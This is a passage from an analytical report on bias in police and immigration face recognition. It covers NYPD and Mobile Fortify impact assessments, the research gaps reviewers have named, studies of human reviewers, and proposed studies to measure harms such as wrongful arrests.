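New York's police must publish their view of disparate impact, so outsiders can compare it with what inspectors found. For the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022), the city's inspector general for the police reviewed 36 of the department's policies and found that only five addressed unequal effects of the technology itself. Much of the text was boilerplate and too general for the inspector general to carry out the annual audit the law required, so the office made 15 recommendations instead.

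Some assessments have changed written policies. The inspector general asked for a separate policy for each technology, and the city council made this a legal requirement in 2025. The current policy on face searches, *Facial Recognition: Impact and Use Policy* (February 2026), sets out which adjustments staff may make to a picture, as the inspector general had asked. Its health and safety section closely follows the inspector general's suggested wording. But the policy still doesn't name the outside agencies that may receive results, and refers only to "partnering law enforcement and city agencies".

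The department writes that it "does not believe" the technology has shown any disparate impact. It cites federal tests that found major improvements in such software, and notes that several people review each match. It gives no error rates by group and no breakdown of the people its searches return or its officers arrest. Its list of people for whom some studies found differences in accuracy includes "groups other than non-white males", which literally includes White men. This suggests that nobody checked the section very carefully.

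The department issued this version ten months after its officers arrested Trevis Williams. In it, the department says that nobody has ever been arrested "solely" because of a face match, which is true of Williams only because a witness also picked him out of a line-up. His lawyers at the Legal Aid Society, a New York charity, say they have seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The other six would raise the number of known American cases from 13 to 19.

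On 17 November 2026 the inspector general published another report, this time on face searches. It found that the department largely complied with the law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The police said they were reviewing the report. The inspector general had also found in 2022 that the department largely met the law's requirements, so compliance has done little to fix the weaknesses. Better records matter most here, because without them neither the police nor the inspector general can test the claim that human review prevents disparate impacts.

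### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets American immigration agents photograph someone's face and search government databases for a match. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using it in May 2025. The White House's rules on high-impact AI, issued a month earlier, gave agencies a year to document their impact assessments.

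The department's January 2026 list of AI systems described the app as high-impact and deployed. Customs and Border Protection said it had sufficient monitoring. ICE said it was still developing its monitoring and would identify the app's potential effects in an impact assessment, so it had not finished that assessment eight months after agents started using the app. By then agents had used it more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit that Illinois and Chicago filed that month.

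The news site 404 Media obtained an earlier document, a 2025 privacy form of the kind staff use to decide whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. According to the form, people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. The department says that the app is lawful, uses a high matching threshold, searches only limited immigration data, and is subject to privacy oversight. It has not published error rates that would show how much the threshold helps.

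*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents used the app in Minneapolis during an operation that led to, by the city's estimate, 4,000 arrests. Agents don't know people's immigration status when they first meet them, so they also collect information about citizens. The article, which draws on a campaign group's submission to a UN expert on racism, argues that Black migrants face both more scans and more errors. The claim about scans is plausible, but the article has no count of scans by race to support it. The evidence on errors comes from older research on other software. An assessment before May 2025 could have tested the app's error rates and required agents to record whom they scanned.

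### What separates these cases

| System | Testing before commitment | Who could say no | What the public could read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Two rounds of bias tests, then a short pilot | An elected city government | A register entry, and later code and results through journalists | Cancelled |
| Essex live cameras | A two-day trial, with independent results a year later | The force itself | The equality assessment and both studies | Paused, then resumed with new settings |
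| Police National Database | Bias found after years of use | Police chiefs | Nothing about the bias until December 2025 | Threshold raised and lowered again, replacement bought |
| New York face searches | No local results by group published | The police department | A policy without figures | New wording |
| Mobile Fortify | ICE's assessment unfinished after eight months of use | The department itself | An entry in a list of AI systems | Still in use |

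Early testing seems to matter mostly because it makes it easy to stop using a system. Amsterdam still had caseworkers who could immediately take over again. British police had been searching the database for years before they learned of the bias, and detectives complained as soon as a higher threshold gave them fewer leads.

Who makes the decision also matters. Groot Wassink had to answer to a city council in a country where a similar scandal had brought down the government, and he overruled a team that wanted to continue. In Essex, the officer who authorises deployments also wrote the assessment. This self-assessment still led to a pause, but the officer's dual role may explain why the force's summary does not mention the four Black people among the six misidentified.

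The evidence that publishing findings changes what is deployed is weaker. Amsterdam stopped its pilot more than a year before journalists published their investigation, and Essex had commissioned its independent tests before the press criticised its first assessment. Publication has mainly let outsiders check official claims, as with the Cambridge study. Fear of publicity may have more effect, judging by Groot Wassink's explanation to the council.

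Five public cases can't show how often assessments work. Organisations may drop biased systems at the planning stage without anyone hearing of it, which would make assessments look less effective than they are. Amsterdam's decision to cancel Smart Check was also easy, because the system was no better than the caseworkers. The decision is harder when a system is both useful and biased, as the police chiefs believed their face search to be. None of the five organisations has permanently given up a system that it still considered useful.

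## What research has not yet measured

Before cancelling Smart Check, Amsterdam counted how many honest applicants the model flagged in each group. Very few studies of bias in security and safety systems go that far. Most measure only the software's error rate, and people who review the field have pointed out this gap since at least 2020.

### The gaps that reviewers named

Drozdowski, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Bias in Biometrics*, surveyed research on systems that recognise people by their faces, fingerprints and other physical traits. Their summary table has 54 entries, of which 39 concern faces and ten concern fingerprints. Only two cover spoof detection. They asked for:

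- separate figures for false positives and false negatives, instead of overall accuracy
- analysis of combined traits, such as race and sex together
- tests that separate demographic causes from others, such as lighting
- more work on fingerprints and spoof detection
- research on how human biases affect the use of these systems
- a framework for assessing the impact on people

With a good camera, lighting and algorithm, errors can become so rare that a large ratio between groups' error rates may hardly matter. That may be true at an airport gate, but police often search with blurred pictures and run so many searches that even rare errors add up.

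Four years later, Kleidermacher and colleagues repeated most of this list. They added that few researchers had studied social impact, and gave the example of someone jailed after a false match. They also asked whether biased malware filters help explain why infection rates differ so much between countries, which still seems to be an open question. Developers may train these filters on apps that are typical worldwide but not in places where people use other app stores and older phones.

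CREST, a British research centre on security threats, published a review of bias in biometrics that included 23 papers. None dealt with disability or sexuality, although the reviewers had searched for both. They also warned that a fix that works in one setting may not work in another. The newest research they cite dates from 2022, so the review doesn't cover later developments.

*Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), by the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reports that accuracy has improved in laboratory research but that real-world performance is still not fully understood.

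### What newer work has added

Researchers have made most progress on reporting false matches and false non-matches separately. ISO/IEC 19795-10, an international standard published in 2024, calls for both rates for each group but doesn't prescribe a single fairness score, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). The standard also recommends one threshold for everyone, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026). Some researchers instead give each group the threshold that suits it best, which makes software look fairer than it is. If 0.6 suits one group and 0.7 suits another, a police force that uses 0.6 for both will get extra false matches for the second group.

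Research on causes other than demographics is also further along. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) reports that photographs of two different people are more likely to match if both are underexposed or both overexposed, and that two photographs of the same person are less likely to match if their exposure differs greatly. A camera that underexposes dark skin could therefore create a gap in error rates between groups that looks like a flaw in the software, and better lighting might reduce it.

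Synthetic faces could help here, because researchers can change one feature at a time. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) compared results from synthetic and real faces. On real faces, one system's false match rate was 2.5 times the median group's rate for Indian faces, and 0.3 times that rate for White faces. The order of the groups was similar on synthetic faces (rank correlation 0.75), but less so for pictures of security-camera quality (0.57). Synthetic faces can therefore suggest which groups are at risk, but they can't replace tests on real pictures.

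The same study also measured bias in likelihood ratios, which are closer to what a court hears. Forensic examiners can use these ratios to express how many times more likely the resemblance is if the pictures show one person than if they show two. When the researchers converted scores to ratios in the same way for everyone, the ratios were too high for Indian and Black faces and too low for White faces. The groups differed by a factor of about 6 to 15 on one set of real faces, depending on the software, and by a factor of about 2 on another. The same ratio could therefore be weaker evidence when the defendant is Black.

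Researchers have given less attention to combined traits, such as race and gender. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) compared five commercial services and found lower accuracy for Asian women. *CIFA* (2026) proposes a method that searches combinations of traits and conditions to find the group the software serves worst.

Testing combinations of traits is difficult because each extra trait shrinks the groups. If researchers divide 400 volunteers evenly by two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands, each of the 36 groups has about 11 people. Even if the software treated everyone alike, there would be about an 84% chance that at least one group looked significantly worse at the usual 5% level. Researchers who find a worst group this way need to repeat the test on new people.

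Research on disability bias in these systems has barely begun. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) found that two commercial tools did worse on 200 faces of people with Down syndrome than on 200 faces of people without it. But the study tested automatic labels such as age and gender, so it doesn't show whether people with Down syndrome are more likely to fail an identity check.

Research on bias in fingerprint recognition is still limited. *SLAPBench* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models, rather than the software that police and phones use, on prints from 88 people. One model's error rate was 18.3% for White people and 4.4% for Black people, but *SLAPBench* warns against reading much into the difference because only 17 of the people were Black. *Video-Based Palm-Vein Authentication under Challenging Conditions* (2026), which covers a related technology, calls its fairness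 audit preliminary for the same reason.

Tests of fingerprint software need thousands of people to detect small differences between groups, because errors are rare. Kleidermacher and colleagues ask how large a test would have to be to show that true match rates of 99.5% for men and 99.2% for women differ. By a standard calculation, it would need about 11,000 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. They also describe a study that included 9,112 White people, in which the gap between Black and White people would have disappeared if 13 more of the White people had matched.

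Since 2020, researchers have tested spoof detection by ethnic group and in different lighting, but they have still not tracked what happens to people after a spoofer enters their accounts.

### Human reviewers and line-ups

Researchers have also started to measure what happens after the software makes a mistake. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, ran four commercial algorithms on good portraits of about 2,000 people. They picked pairs of different people whom each algorithm would wrongly match at a loose, medium or strict setting. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

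The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches from the loose setting and 21% of those from the strict one. At a strict setting, the software matches two strangers only if they look very alike, so the errors that remain are the hardest to spot. The volunteers' error rates also varied almost twofold between algorithms that were about equally accurate. A police force that compares products only on accuracy could therefore buy the one whose mistakes its staff are least likely to notice.

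This is not a reason for police to lower their thresholds, because a stricter setting is much safer overall, even though human review removes a smaller share of its errors. In a million comparisons of different people, a setting that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which these volunteers would accept about 90. A setting that wrongly matches one in 100,000 produces ten, of which they would accept two or three.

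The volunteers didn't know what the algorithm had decided, and the pictures were sharp, so real reviewers may well do worse, though trained ones may do better. The experiment compared settings and algorithms but not demographic groups, so it can't show whether reviewers miss more errors for Black faces than for White ones.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) studies the next step, in which a witness sees a line-up containing the software's top match for someone who isn't in the database. A witness picked out Trevis Williams from such a line-up.

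Nobody has yet measured how often mistaken face matches lead to jail. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the trend in a harm with the trend in people's exposure to it. For example, if known wrongful arrests doubled while searches tripled, the risk per search would have fallen. They tried this for American arrests after face matches but labelled the question "unclassifiable" because there is no inventory of police searches.

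### What researchers measure instead

Rismani and colleagues sorted their 791 measures by the five kinds of harm that Shelby and colleagues had defined.

| Kind of harm | Measures | What they assess |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | Privacy, influence on users and well-being, but not violence that technology makes easier |
| Societal | 205 | How well people understand a system, and how much energy it uses |
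| Allocative | 198 | Who gets good or bad results, usually judged from the model or its output |
| Representational | 104 | How a system portrays groups, but not how people interact with it |
| Quality of service | 53 | Performance for different groups, with 90.6% assessing only the model or its output |

Shelby and colleagues classify wrongful arrests as societal harm, but none of the 205 measures in the societal row covers political, economic or cultural harm, so none would capture an arrest. Across all 257 papers, Rismani and colleagues found no study that traced a measurement of one component to harm that people later suffered. Almost none of the measures track a system over time, so they could miss a debt that grows or a job lost months after an arrest.

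The review covers computing papers up to August 2023. It leaves out robots, cars and criminology, so it doesn't count work such as the studies of racial gaps in arrests. But computer scientists design most of the tests that vendors and agencies use, so their habits affect what impact assessments include.

### Why the harm goes unmeasured

Agencies often don't record a system's failures. A detective has little reason to write down a lead that goes nowhere, and leaving those leads out makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose face searches produce 1,000 leads, of which 400 are wrong, and detectives log all the correct leads but only a quarter of the wrong ones. The log would then contain 700 leads, 100 of them wrong, for an error rate of 14% when the true rate is 40%.

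Defendants often don't know that police used facial recognition software. In 2024 The Washington Post examined records of more than 1,000 American investigations that had involved it and found that police routinely failed to tell the people they charged. A New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that a defendant was entitled to details of the software that had helped identify him, but courts elsewhere don't have to follow that decision.

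The EU has eased its legal limits on using data about race and disability for bias checks, but an agency can't run those checks if it hasn't collected the data, and few agencies have a reason to ask claimants about a disability. Researchers also lack demographic data, because most public collections of spoofed faces don't label it.

Vendors hold some of the evidence too. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) points out that police often buy facial recognition from companies that limit access to the model, its training data and its evaluation. Drozdowski and colleagues similarly complained that other scientists can't repeat research done on private databases.

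Public databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps before a case appears in one. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and get the record to a person who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition. If half the cases pass each step, one in 64 appears. If only 40% of another group's cases pass each step, one in 244 appears, so that group's cases are about a quarter as likely to be included. The researchers say dramatic cases with vocal, well-resourced, English-speaking victims are the most likely to appear.

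The EU's AI Act requires companies and agencies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

### Four studies that could measure it

The most useful study would follow every face search to the end of the case. Researchers would link search logs, operators' decisions, custody records and court outcomes, and count, for each ethnic group, how many arrests that began with a match ended without a charge. Comparing these with arrests for the same offences that began with a witness or a tip-off would show whether ordinary detective work does any better.

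A study of whether face matches lead to wrongful arrests more often for Black and Asian people would have to be national. For example, British police might make 10,000 arrests a year after face matches, 2,000 of them of Black and Asian people. If 2% of those 2,000 arrests were wrongful, compared with 1% of the rest, there would be 40 wrongful arrests of Black and Asian people and 80 of other people. A national study would detect this gap about 85% of the time. A typical single force would have about one wrongful arrest in the first group and two in the second, too few to show a difference. The main weakness of a national study is that a dropped charge doesn't prove innocence, and some innocent people plead guilty. It would also miss searches that officers never logged.

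Researchers could learn what a system changes by comparing places that get it at different times. British forces can start to adopt the new search software in 2027. If the Home Office chose the order at random, researchers could compare the number of people questioned and then cleared per 1,000 searches in forces that had switched and forces that had not. That would improve on the American study of 268 cities, because those cities chose their own adoption dates. A random order needn't delay any force if the roll-out takes months anyway.

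With only 43 police forces in England and Wales, the study could detect changes in common outcomes, such as needless questioning, but probably not in wrongful arrests. Forces also share leads, so a mistake by one force's software could lead to an arrest by another.

An impact assessment needs blind tests that add known false matches to reviewers' normal queue. Researchers could use the same tests to compare how often reviewers accept the planted matches for each ethnic group. Airports already do something similar when they add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Edakoth and colleagues' method can supply the false matches, because it selects those that a particular algorithm makes at a particular threshold. To tell a 10% acceptance rate from a 20% one, researchers would need about 200 planted matches per group, a small fraction of a month's real searches.

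All the planted faces should belong to volunteers, and someone must withdraw each match before an investigator acts on it. The study's main weakness is that operators who know about the test may look more carefully than usual. The study would end at the operator's decision, so it couldn't measure how an arrest harms someone.

To measure how being wrongly flagged affects people, researchers have to ask them. They would get names from an agency's records and ask about lost pay, debt, housing, health and trust in officials. They could also ask about ethnicity and disability, so that independent researchers would hold those data instead of the agency. Where a system uses a fraud score, people just below the cutoff make a good comparison group. If investigators open a case above a score of 0.7, honest claimants who scored 0.71 should be much like honest claimants who scored 0.69, so later differences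 between them probably come from the investigation.

The people worst affected are the hardest to survey. Suppose 100 of 1,000 wrongly flagged people lost their homes, and 20% of those 100 answer a survey, compared with 50% of the other 900. About 4% of respondents would have lost their homes, when the true figure for the whole group is 10%. Researchers can reduce this error by adding official records, as Statistics Netherlands did when it compared affected families with similar ones after the childcare benefits affair. Records cover people who don't answer surveys, but they miss harms that no office writes down, such as fear of applying for help again.
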